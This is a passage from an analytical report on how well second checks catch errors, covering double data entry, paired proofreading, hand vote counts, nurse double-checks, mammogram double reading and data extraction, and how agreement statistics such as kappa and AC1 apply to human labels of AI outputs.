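*Double Entry*, a poster by Maxim, Curtis and colleagues on 101 of these students, reports that partner reading left 4.7 times as many errors as double entry. Partner reading took the least elapsed time, but it requires two people. The table sets double entry at 100, and its last column counts both people's time.

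| Method | Errors left, as a multiple of double entry | Time on the clock | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Solo reading | 2 | 75 | 75 |
| Visual checking | 2.4 | 69 | 69 |
| Partner reading | 4.7 | 63 | 125 |

Partner reading was therefore the least accurate method and also the most expensive in working time.

*Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found hardly any relationship between time and accuracy in 154 students who had used the same four methods (r = .14, p = .075), which gives little support to the idea that people did badly at partner reading because they hurried. These students probably include many of the 101, since ages in both groups ranged from 18 to 50 with nearly identical averages. However, many students had corrected every error, and with so many perfect scores the correlation would be small even if speed did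 matter. The sheets were perfectly legible and the room was quiet, so all the methods probably did better than they would in a busy office.

By contrast, an earlier, smaller experiment by Johnson and colleagues found no significant difference between double entry and partner reading (p = .678). Of its 38 students, 19 used double entry, 12 used visual checking and 7 listened to a partner. The double-entry students were left with an average of 0.47 errors in 680 entries, and the partner-reading students with 1.14. With only 7 people in one group, the difference would have had to be very large to be significant. The researchers were still collecting data and expected a significant difference by the end. Maxim and colleagues report that a 2013 article by Barchard and Verenikina, which compared the same three methods, found double entry the most accurate.

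In the 38-person poster, visual checking left more errors than reading aloud, an average of 12.42, but this difference was not significant either (p = .224), although the poster's title claims that reading aloud is better. In the experiment with 101 students, visual checking did better. It is hard to tell from the posters whether checking with a partner is better or worse than checking silently.

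Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) ran the largest of the Nevada experiments, the only four-method comparison here to have passed peer review. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, they assigned 412 undergraduates to the same four methods and again found double entry substantially more accurate than the rest. Solo reading was often substantially more accurate than partner reading. Their recommendations for researchers who can't use double entry include solo reading and visual checking but not partner reading.

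One plausible reason people check better alone than with a partner is that a student reading alone sees both the paper and the screen, while in partner reading neither person does. The listener also works at the reader's pace. In the 38-person experiment, a student who suspected an error had to say "verify" and wait for the staff member to read the value again.

The material may also have been hard to follow by ear. According to Angosta and colleagues, the sheets included single words that were often misspelled, and letter responses that had to be entered in the spreadsheet as numbers. A listener can't hear a misspelling unless the reader spells the word out. Simple labels such as "pass" and "fail" don't have this problem, so partner reading may do less badly with them than it did in Nevada. The problem could return if the reader dictates transcript numbers, codes from a long list or written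 reasons.

In the 2019 experiment, whenever students using double entry left an error behind, they had responded to the program's mismatch warning by making the two versions match without going back to the paper. Sometimes they introduced a new error in doing so. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person make the corrections, which is the same idea as sending disagreements between reviewers to an adjudicator. The students' mistakes are also a reason for the adjudicator to read the output itself rather than only choose between the two reviewers' labels.

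All of these students were correcting a file that somebody else had filled in. In an earlier experiment, *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 undergraduates typed 30 data sheets themselves, using double entry, single entry with visual checking, or single entry alone. Maxim and colleagues report that visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry. Double entry therefore also does well when people create the entries. This is closer to what reviewers of AI outputs do, although the students were copying answers rather than deciding them.

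### Pairs of proofreaders

Proofreading is closer to reviewing, because the reader has to recognise errors without a correct copy to compare against. The nearest thing to a direct test of one person reading to another is a proofreading experiment by Riefer (1993). One person read a passage aloud while a partner followed silently. In the comparison condition, one person read aloud and the other silently, but they worked separately. The team found no more errors than the two people working separately.

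In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) suggest that Riefer's result arose because the partners never discussed the errors. They tested pairs who did, using 48 Japanese students, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Everyone read the same ten pages, which contained 20 misprints. Each pair shared one booklet and had to talk about the errors they found. The researchers forbade partners to split the work so that one read and the other checked, much as a caller and a recorder do.

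The pairs found an average of 9.94 misprints and the single readers 6.31. This is a comparison of two people with one, however, and two people who read separately and pooled their findings would also have found more than 6.31. The single readers' results allow a rough estimate of how many. If a single reader finds a misprint with probability d, at least one of two separate readers finds it with probability

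1 − (1 − d)²

The text contained ten surface errors, such as a missing or transposed character, and ten contextual errors, such as "nurse" where the passage called for "doctor". A reader can spot a surface error by looking at one word but has to follow the meaning to find a contextual one. Single readers found 24% of the surface errors and 39% of the contextual errors.

| Type of misprint | Single reader | Two separate readers, estimated | Pair in discussion |
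|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (10) | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Contextual (10) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| All (20) | 6.3 | 10.5 | 9.9 |

The estimates are upper limits, because they assume that all the misprints of a given kind were equally hard to find.

Discussion helped readers find surface errors. Pairs found more than twice as many as single readers did, so two people working separately would have found fewer even if they never caught the same misprint. Nihei and colleagues think that a person reading alone follows the meaning and unconsciously corrects small misprints. Single readers who took longer tended to find more contextual errors and, if anything, fewer surface errors, which fits this explanation. In a pair, each reader could point out a kind of error that the other had not been looking for. The pairs also seemed to improve in the second half, though the result was not significant (p = .082).

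Finding contextual errors is the better comparison for judging a chatbot's answer, because it depends on understanding the text. The pairs did not do significantly better on these errors than a single person (p = .409), and they may have done worse than two people reading separately. Nihei and colleagues' conclusion that discussion outperformed the sum of two independent readings holds only for surface errors. Over all 20 misprints, the pairs' score of 9.94 was less than twice the single reader's.

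Discussion also took longer, at about 28 minutes for a pair compared with 18 for a single reader. The pair therefore used roughly three times the working time of one reader, or one and a half times that of two separate readers. For most audits of AI outputs, I expect separate reading to be the better use of two people's time. I would keep discussion for practice items, where partners can learn what kinds of fault to look for before the real labelling starts.

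Some of the benefit of a caller may come from the reading aloud itself. Cushing and Bodner's *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* compared reading aloud with reading silently and reading in a deliberately awkward font meant to slow participants down, as described in The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022). Reading aloud helped even without a partner. Together with the Nevada result for solo reading, this suggests that a reviewer can get the same kind of benefit by reading the output aloud alone.

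Proofreading experiments are less clear about whether the second reader needs to be a new person. In Kawado and colleagues' study, a different operator caught far more errors than the one who had made them. But *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, which tracked readers' eye movements in two experiments, found no significant disadvantage for people who proofread their own writing, even after the researchers had made them overfamiliar with it. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. Someone who misread a handwritten 7 as a 1 may well misread it again, while an author usually knows which word they meant to write.

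The same eye-tracking experiments found that readers missed wrong words more often than misspellings. A recording error is usually like a wrong word. If a reviewer types 0 instead of 1, the label is still valid, so it doesn't look odd to someone scanning the column.

### Counting ballots by hand

Vote counters have developed a version of read-and-record review with more people in it. Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012), in *Post-Election Auditing*, had groups of participants count ballots by two procedures that American election officials use. In the read-and-mark procedure, as Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* describes it, four people have separate jobs:

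1. The first takes the ballots from an unsorted stack and calls out the vote on each one.
2. The second looks at the same ballot to confirm that the call is right, and puts the ballots into stacks of ten.
3. The third and fourth each record the tally.

In the sort-and-stack procedure, three people count one contest at a time. Each has a tally sheet, and they do not divide the roles.

Rice University reports an error rate of 0.5% to 1% for read-and-mark and up to 2% for sort-and-stack. This is the most favourable result for calling and recording in any of these experiments, and Rice University partly credits the division of labour. But read-and-mark used four people and sort-and-stack used three, so the extra person may also have helped. One of the four had only to look at the ballot during each call and check what the caller said. Nobody does this in ordinary read-and-record review, because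 the recorder is looking at the spreadsheet.

Some election specialists prefer the other procedure. *Orange County, CA* (2020), a report on a pilot audit from the American election-security group Verified Voting, calls hand counts the most accurate way to tabulate a single contest when officials do them properly, typically by sorting and stacking. To support this, the report cites a proposal for election rules rather than an experiment. The disagreement may be partly about what "properly" involves, since Verified Voting has in mind methods that let people verify each stack. Sorting makes some mistakes easy to see, because one vote for Smith stands out when somebody leafs through a pile of votes for Jones. Reviewers of AI outputs could do the same by grouping the outputs they marked as failing and skimming the group for any that don't belong.

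Mistakes in the final counts were common even with several people watching. Goggin and colleagues found that 46.7% of groups reported a wrong total for at least one of four candidates, and 40.0% reported a wrong number of valid ballots. The average error in the candidates' totals was 1.4%. Each group had only 120 ballots and two contests to count, and the second contest took about 14 minutes, or 7 seconds a ballot.

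These percentages aren't directly comparable with a rate of wrong labels. A count can be right even if the group misses one vote for a candidate, as long as it also credits that candidate with someone else's vote. An audit of AI outputs needs each output labelled correctly, so mistakes that cancel in a total still matter, especially if researchers want to compare the human labels with an LLM judge's one by one. But people can also lose their place in a tally in ways they can't when every output has its own row.

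### How common recording errors are

The value of a recorder depends on how many slips there are to catch. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the error rates after removing outliers:

| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Double data entry | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |
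| Single data entry | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |

The 0.34% error rate for single entry in the Japanese register was therefore quite typical. In Garza and colleagues' pooled figures, double entry has about half the error rate of single entry, a much smaller improvement than the 88.3% detection rate in Japan would suggest. The pooled rates come from different studies, which used different data and counted errors differently, so Kawado and colleagues' direct comparison is the better evidence on how many errors a second typist removes. Garza and colleagues' figures are more useful for the general scale of the problem.

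At the pooled rate for single entry, a reviewer who labels 1,000 outputs would enter about three labels wrongly. The worked example assumed ten, which made read-and-record review look more useful. If the true figure is nearer to three, and a read-back finds about 60% of those errors, having a recorder present for the whole batch would correct only about two labels.

But averages can hide a bad recording procedure. Single-entry error rates in the review went as high as 6.5%, and in *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, a study of depression after stroke, the team found an error rate of 9.6% when they re-entered a sample of their data. Four-fifths of the errors involved one psychiatric interview, whose scores staff had to copy from a 32-page booklet onto a separate sheet before typing them in. Reviewers who write verdicts in the margins of a long transcript and later transfer them to a spreadsheet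 add the same step. They can avoid it by typing the label while the output is still open, or by using a form that shows one output at a time, which also prevents entries in the wrong row. A form that accepts only the permitted labels will also prevent invalid entries such as 11, but it won't catch a valid label entered by mistake, such as 0 instead of 1.

Medical record abstraction, the task in the table that most resembles labelling, has the highest error rate. In this task, someone reads a patient's notes and picks out the facts that a study needs, such as whether the patient had a particular complication. They have to find and interpret the relevant passage before typing anything. The pooled error rate for abstraction is about 23 times that of single data entry, and rates in individual studies ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%.

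Garza and colleagues relied on one rater to extract the error figures from the papers, and had the same rater redo a tenth of them at least a year later. The second extraction scored 85% for consistency with the first on the number of errors. The rater had to work out which number in a paper was the right one, which is harder than copying it correctly. A partner taking dictation would not have caught a wrong choice, because they would have written down whichever number the rater read out.

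## Clinical studies of independent second checks

A second person who goes back to the source can catch misreadings as well as typing mistakes. *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases* (Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin, 2008) used double entry to check several databases at one academic medical centre and found error rates between 2.3% and 26.9%, compared with Garza and colleagues' pooled rate of 0.29% for single data entry. Some of the errors in these databases were typing mistakes, but others occurred because staff misinterpreted the original information, so a better data-entry form would have fixed only part of the problem.

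Medical researchers have also tested second checks on work that needs more judgement than typing. They could usually compare both people's results with an outside standard, such as a planted error or a later cancer diagnosis, and count the mistakes that both missed. Audits of AI outputs often have no such standard.

### Nurses checking each other's doses

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, each nurse compares the medicine with the patient's chart without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse first shares information with the other, such as the name of the drug.

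Independent checks are rare in practice, according to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article against mandatory double-checking. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for nearly 70% of the doses, but the nurses did one in only 1% of those cases and shared information as they checked in 93%. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Where policy required a check, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a second check.

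A primed check resembles read-and-record review with an attentive recorder, because the second person hears the answer before looking. The result is therefore discouraging, but the comparison behind it is weak. Only 231 doses lacked the required check, and nurses may have skipped it for simple doses, which would hide some of the benefit. Where the check was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37, perhaps because a nurse who asks for a check when unsure pays more attention to it than one who is following a rule.

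The hospital's nurses did too few independent checks for the researchers to judge whether independence helps. Westbrook's team therefore ran a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 simulations, two nurses gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. The nurses used single checking for some sets and independent double checking for others, in random order.

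The last column below is a rough calculation of what the pairs would have found if the two nurses' misses had been independent. It assumes that both nurses in a pair were as good as the average single nurse in that row.

| | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
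| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the pairs missed 22.3% of the planted errors, about twice the 11.4% expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to that expected rate, while early-career nurses did no better in pairs than alone (they appeared to do worse, but the difference was not significant). The researchers partly attributed this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Early-career nurses' detection was 26% better when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. I would treat the difference by experience with some caution because the trial was small and it is odd that the less experienced nurses did better alone.

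Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This presumably refers to each nurse's own performance, because pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. The second check still helped, but part of its benefit only offset a less careful first check.

Using separate spreadsheets to hide A's labels from B prevents copying but not social loafing, because A may still take less care, knowing that B will look at the same outputs. When an audit double-labels only a sample of outputs, it may help not to tell the reviewers which outputs those are.

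In an earlier randomised simulation, double-checking also caught more errors than single checking but still missed many. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found planted errors, compared with two of the 22 told to check singly. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured her. Reviewers who discuss an AI output before both have recorded a label run the same risk.

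There is little other evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review that predates the 2026 trial, covered 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase, though the comparison can't rule out that other changes in the unit made up for the lost checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively.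 The 2026 trial gives that position some support, at least for experienced staff.

Hospital records don't reliably show whether a check was independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a documented check may have been anything from a separate verification to a collaborative confirmation. A second column of labels in a spreadsheet doesn't reliably show independence either.

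A check can also fail because it doesn't cover the step that went wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and passed it. In the other 15, they presumably never checked that step.

The resuscitation researchers counted mistakes in ordering a medicine as well as in preparing it. In Westbrook's observational study, her team counted an error only when a nurse departed from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so the study was not designed to find wrong orders. If a doctor had ordered the wrong dose, two nurses who gave it as written would have made no error by this definition. They would be in the same position as two reviewers who correctly apply a faulty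 rubric.

### Mammograms read by two people

Reading a mammogram is closer to labelling a difficult AI output, because the reader can't look up the right answer on a chart. In many European screening programmes, two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Reading is blinded if the second reader can't see the first one's decision. "Independent" doesn't always mean blinded, since *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* uses it for readings in which the second reader knows the first one's opinion.

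Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded reading in 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For 34.2% of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader by showing the word "Entered" in its place. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the final decision.

Second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to recall when they could see it. Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with 74.7% of visible recall decisions and 69.8% of hidden ones. When the first reader had not chosen recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. One possible reason is that first readers decide against recall about 95% of the time, so the second reader learns little from seeing that decision. In an audit of AI outputs, the equivalent would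 be a reviewer who is swayed by a colleague's rare "fail" but not by a routine "pass".

Copying matters because an agreed recall usually skips arbitration. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of the women whose second reader was blinded and 4.16% of the others. Of these recalls, 22.1% led to a cancer diagnosis in the blinded group, compared with 20.6% in the unblinded group. The share of cancers found did not clearly differ (82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without).

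Cooper and colleagues did not assign blinding at random, so blinding may not explain the whole difference in recalls. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although there was no earlier decision for them to see. The blinded centres may have had more experienced readers or different patients, but the recall result was similar in the six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a somewhat less likely explanation.

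A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), which Cooper and colleagues describe, found a larger benefit from blinding. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinded reading found 83.1% of cancers and unblinded reading 75.5%. It also produced more false alarms, at 2.6% of women screened compared with 2.2%. The Dutch researchers later asked third readers to settle the disagreements retrospectively, to estimate what arbitration would have done:

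| How the programme handles disagreement | Cancers found, unblinded | Cancers found, blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Let a third reader decide | 72.7% | 76% |

Blinding exposes more disagreements, but that helps only if they are resolved correctly. The third readers sometimes sided with the reader who had missed the cancer, so more than half of the gain from blinding disappeared. But arbitration also cut the recall rate under blinded reading from 3.3% to 2.2%. The worked example with 1,000 outputs doesn't include missed failures of this kind because it assumes a perfect adjudicator. A team auditing for rare, dangerous outputs might prefer the original Dutch rule, which would treat an output as a possible failure if either reviewer flags it.

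Many cancers in the English data still went undetected after two blinded readings. Among the women whose second reader was blinded, doctors diagnosed 4,123 cancers at screening or within the next three years. First readers had flagged 3,066 of these and second readers 3,226. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 230, but the programme failed to detect 768, or 19% of the total. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at screening, and arbitrators may have dismissed others. Still, the second reading and arbitration together recovered only 289 of the 1,057 cancers that first readers missed, or about 27%, compared with 95% in the simplest calculation with independent errors.

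Because biopsies and later diagnoses don't depend on the readers' agreement, the researchers could find cases where both readers were wrong, which kappa can't identify. They couldn't tell, however, whether a reader had overlooked a suspicious area or had seen it and followed a recall threshold that was too high. Only reviewing the missed images could help separate an interpretation error from a fault in the guidance.

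Using proven cancers as the outside standard also has a weakness. If a study counts every proven cancer as a success, the second reader gets credit even for finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient, and finding those could lead to needless treatment. Cooper and colleagues cite an analysis in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade than the rest, so some of them might have been harmless.

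### Extracting data from published papers

Systematic reviewers copy the relevant figures from many studies onto a form, a task called data extraction. Either one person extracts the data and a second verifies them, or two people extract them separately and settle any differences. The verifier sees the first person's answers, much like an unblinded second reader.

Having two people extract data separately seems to reduce errors only a little compared with having one person verify another's work. In the pilot study *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*, Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned reviewers to extract or to verify. The error rate was 17.7% with a verifier and 14.5% with double extraction, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*.

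A later trial, reported in *Data abstraction assistant new tool saves time without compromising accuracy*, found an even smaller difference. It tested Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each extracted item to its place in the paper. Each pair of extractors took data from six studies, using each of three methods on two of them. The error rate was 17% with the software and a verifier, 16% with a verifier but no software, and 15% with two independent extractors and adjudication. Independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer per paper than verification without the software. The researchers concluded that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

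A verifier probably does well at this task because the right figure is usually in the paper, where anyone who suspects a mistake can look it up. Some labels for AI outputs can be checked the same way. A log shows whether a coding agent edited a file, so a reviewer who checks a colleague's label against the log may do nearly as well as one who labels from scratch. Judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound is more like reading a mammogram, so I would hide the first label from the second reviewer.

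Zhu and colleagues ran their own trial, in which far more error remained. They recruited 100 postgraduate students in China, who extracted four numbers from each of 20 published trials: the size of the two patient groups and how many people in each had a particular side effect. Ten of the published trials tested drugs and ten tested non-drug treatments. Afterwards, 43 pairs of students compared their answers and discussed every difference until they agreed.

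| Share of trials with an extraction error | One student | After cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Non-drug trials | 59.9% | 39.5% |

These rates aren't comparable with the 15% above, because a trial counted as wrong if any of its four numbers was wrong. Cross-checking reduced the number of faulty trials by roughly a third. If the students' errors had been independent and their discussions had always reached the right answer, at most 42% of the drug trials and 36% of the non-drug trials would have stayed wrong. The shares would probably have been far lower, since two people who misread a paper will often write down different numbers. The pairs must therefore have shared many mistakes or settled many differences wrongly. They had no third person to adjudicate, were reading papers in a foreign language, and cross-checked after two long sessions of extraction.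 More experienced reviewers would presumably have done better.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a third extractor. That could help with individual mistakes at error rates this high, but their trial can't show whether it would help with a faulty form, because they deliberately excluded that problem. They chose side effects with clear definitions. They also accepted two ways of counting patients, either everyone assigned to a treatment or only those who followed it as planned, and didn't count a mixture of the two as an error. The extraction trial of Data Abstraction Assistant had a similar limitation. Its protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, defines an error as leaving out information that is in the paper or extracting it incorrectly, so a form that asked for the wrong information would produce no errors if people filled it in properly.

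Among studies of data extraction, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, which compared reviews of hip replacement, comes closest to separating the two problems. It distinguishes errors in the figures from differences of selection, where reviewers choose different data from the same paper, such as results from another time point. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports the case study's results for several outcomes. For one outcome, two of the reviews differed from the reference standard in selection at rates of 42% and 25%, and had inaccurate figures at rates of 17% and 13%. Selection caused more of the discrepancies, and careful copying can't prevent differences of selection. These differences were found because separate teams had made different choices, which two extractors following one form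 would have been less likely to do.

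## What paired human labels of AI outputs have shown

People who label AI outputs don't have the outside standards that the clinical researchers had, so they usually report how often two reviewers agreed. That rate depends on the reviewers' accuracy, how common each label is, and what was on each reviewer's screen.

### Three agreement figures for the same labels

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. For each criticism in a review, the scientists first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the evidence for it was sufficient.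 For 27 of the papers, a second scientist did the same work independently.

| Question | Criticisms with two labels | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The same 908 pairs of labels yield a value of 0.28, which is "fair" on the verbal scale that Kim and colleagues use, and a value of 0.82, which is "almost perfect".

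AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate is the agreement expected if both reviewers labelled every item at random, each using each label at their usual rate.

Gwet assumes that reviewers guess only on some items, and that their labels match half the time when they do. He estimates how many items involve guessing from how evenly the labels are split. If π is the average share of items that the two reviewers call correct, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when the labels divide evenly and close to 0 when almost every item gets the same label. Since half the guesses match,

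chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

The formula for three or more labels is slightly different.

Kim and colleagues' published figures fit a case where each scientist called about 88.9% of the criticisms correct. Chance agreement for kappa is then 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803, and for AC1 it is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197:

κ = (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.28

AC1 = (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) ≈ 0.82

As one label becomes more common, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0. A few disagreements can therefore lower kappa a lot but hardly affect AC1.

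Kim and colleagues make AC1 their main measure for this reason, but AC1 doesn't show where the disagreements lie. Both scientists called 743 criticisms correct, so those criticisms also got two ratings for significance. They disagreed on 129, which leaves only 36 that both called incorrect. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Kappa is therefore a more useful warning than AC1 for somebody who wants to find the bad outputs.

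Answers to the evidence question are even more lopsided. If one scientist used each label as often as the other did, both found the evidence insufficient for only about 8 of the 583 criticisms, and they disagreed on another 70. This question has the highest AC1 of the three and the lowest kappa.

Kim and colleagues report that 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human referee on each paper. Scattered errors in single labels would obscure a difference like that but would be unlikely to create it. Kim and colleagues also describe recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, three of which account for most of the incorrect criticisms. This result depends more on the individual labels, because a different group of scientists would probably have marked a rather different set of criticisms as incorrect.

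The scientists may also have agreed on some wrong labels. Kim and colleagues matched them to papers in their own subfields, which makes them better judges, but two scientists in the same subfield may share mistaken assumptions about a method.

When a label is very rare, the counts are more informative than any coefficient. The two annotators in *BAIT* (2026), who labelled news articles rather than AI outputs, checked 50 articles for passages that might trigger a bandwagon effect. One found them in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50, so they had only one marked article in common. Kappa is 0.23, while Gwet's formula gives about 0.89. Kappa is also fragile with so few cases. It would have been 0.54 if they had had two marked articles in common instead of one. A table of four numbers, like the one used earlier to explain kappa, would let readers see all of this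 at once.

### When two people read different text

In Wang and Sang's *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), the two annotators had not been reading the same thing. The study is about AI models that use tools by writing requests in a set format, which software on the server turns into actions. If the model's format and the server's software don't match, the server can report that the model made no request. Wang and Sang counted these lost requests with an automatic text classifier, then checked the classifier against human labels on 98 outputs.

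The first annotator agreed with the classifier on 86.7% of the outputs (kappa 0.713). In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the classifier had found a request and the annotator had not. Eleven of these requests came after a block of code partway through the output, and the annotator had taken the code for the model's answer and stopped reading. In the twelfth case, the request began at character 2,585, but the labelling file had cut every output off at 2,400 characters, so no annotator working from the file could have seen it.

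The annotator then looked again at the 13 disputed outputs, seeing only the passage in question, and changed 10 of the labels to match the classifier's. Kappa rose to 0.936. Wang and Sang decided that this number was not evidence of reliability, because they had reopened only the cases where the annotator and the classifier disagreed, so agreement could rise but not fall.

They therefore recruited a second annotator, who labelled the same outputs under the same written rules, in a different order and without seeing any earlier labels. This annotator saw the outputs without the 2,400-character cut. Kappa was 0.736 across the 97 outputs that both people labelled and 0.967 across the 62 for which both had seen identical text. Those values imply about a dozen disagreements among all 97 outputs and one among the 62, so nearly all the disagreements were on the 35 outputs that the two people had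 seen in different versions.

The display may not explain the whole difference, because the 35 outputs were also the long ones, which is why the first file had cut them. A reader who stops early is more likely to miss something in a long output, even if the file contains the full text. Wang and Sang attribute eleven first-round errors to early stopping and only one to the cut. To separate the two causes, both annotators would have to read the long outputs in full. Until then, 0.967 is best read as the agreement on short outputs.

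The choice of annotator would have changed the study's results. The classifier found lost requests in 80 of 100 outputs from the largest model. Annotators checked a sample of 40 outputs that had received the classifier's strongest verdict. After a third party settled their disagreements, 36 of the 40 were counted as containing a real request, which would lower the classifier's count from 80 to about 72. The first annotator had accepted only 28 of the 40, which would lower the count to 56.

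Two people who read identical text can still miss the same thing if that text is incomplete. Wang and Sang had stored only the first 4,000 characters of each output, and 10 of the 40 sampled outputs from the largest model reached that limit. If a request came after the cut, both annotators would have agreed that there was none. In an audit of long agent logs, the labelling file is therefore worth checking against the original logs before labelling starts, because the agreement figures won't show that text is missing from both annotators' copies.

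### A question that two coders could not settle

Reviewers tend to agree when the answer is visible in the log. *CUA-SWE* (2026), an evaluation of agents that repair visual faults in software by operating a computer, had two people annotate 32 agent sessions. They agreed in all 32 on whether the agent had ever looked at the relevant behaviour on the screen, and in 87.5% on whether it had checked the interface again. They agreed less often on how far the agent had got in interpreting and diagnosing the problem. Many of those disagreements were over whether to enter "not observed" or "unknown", a distinction that depends on how much a reviewer infers from missing evidence.

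Even perfect agreement on 32 sessions is weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers who disagree on 9% of sessions in the long run would still agree on all 32 about one time in twenty.

The adjudication in *CUA-SWE* covered 110 entries on which the reviewers disagreed and changed the first reviewer's label in only 17. These counts don't show whether the first reviewer was right in most of the other 93 or the adjudication favoured the label already in the file.

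Reviewers can also fail to agree at all. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built, which chatted with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Lita wrote notes about itself, and its software was supposed to merge each new note with any older note making the same point. It never merged any, because it compared notes by splitting them into words at the spaces, and the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

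To estimate how many notes a working version would have merged, Ikeda and Ishikawa had an LLM judge decide, for pairs of notes, whether there was any point in storing the second given the first. Based on the judge's answers, the software would have merged 47 of 184 notes, or 25.5%.

To check the judge, two members of the research team separately labelled 100 of the pairs, using the wording that the judge had received. They agreed on 58, for a kappa of 0.02. Coder A called 36 pairs redundant and coder B called 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists. Two people choosing at random at those rates would have had eight or nine in common. AC1 would be about 0.28 for the same labels, because it gives more credit for pairs that neither coder called redundant. On a stricter question, whether two notes recorded the same specific realisation, kappa was 0.08.

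Calibrating Lita's coders by making one of them stricter would probably not have fixed their disagreement, because each applied the label to pairs that the other rejected. Coder B used the label less often, yet coder A rejected 15 of the 24 pairs that B called redundant. In *BAIT*, by contrast, one annotator found signs of negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, which suggests that they had a similar idea of it but different thresholds.

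The disagreement about redundancy probably comes more from the question than from the coders. One of the same coders also sorted seven of Lita's statements about itself into two categories and matched the first author's sorting exactly (a kappa of 1.0), though seven statements are very few. Ikeda and Ishikawa did not test whether different wording would have made the redundancy question easier to answer consistently, so the disagreement could come from a vague rubric or from coders who each misread a usable one.

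They then used the human labels to correct the judge's estimate for its errors, and the answer depended heavily on whose labels they used:

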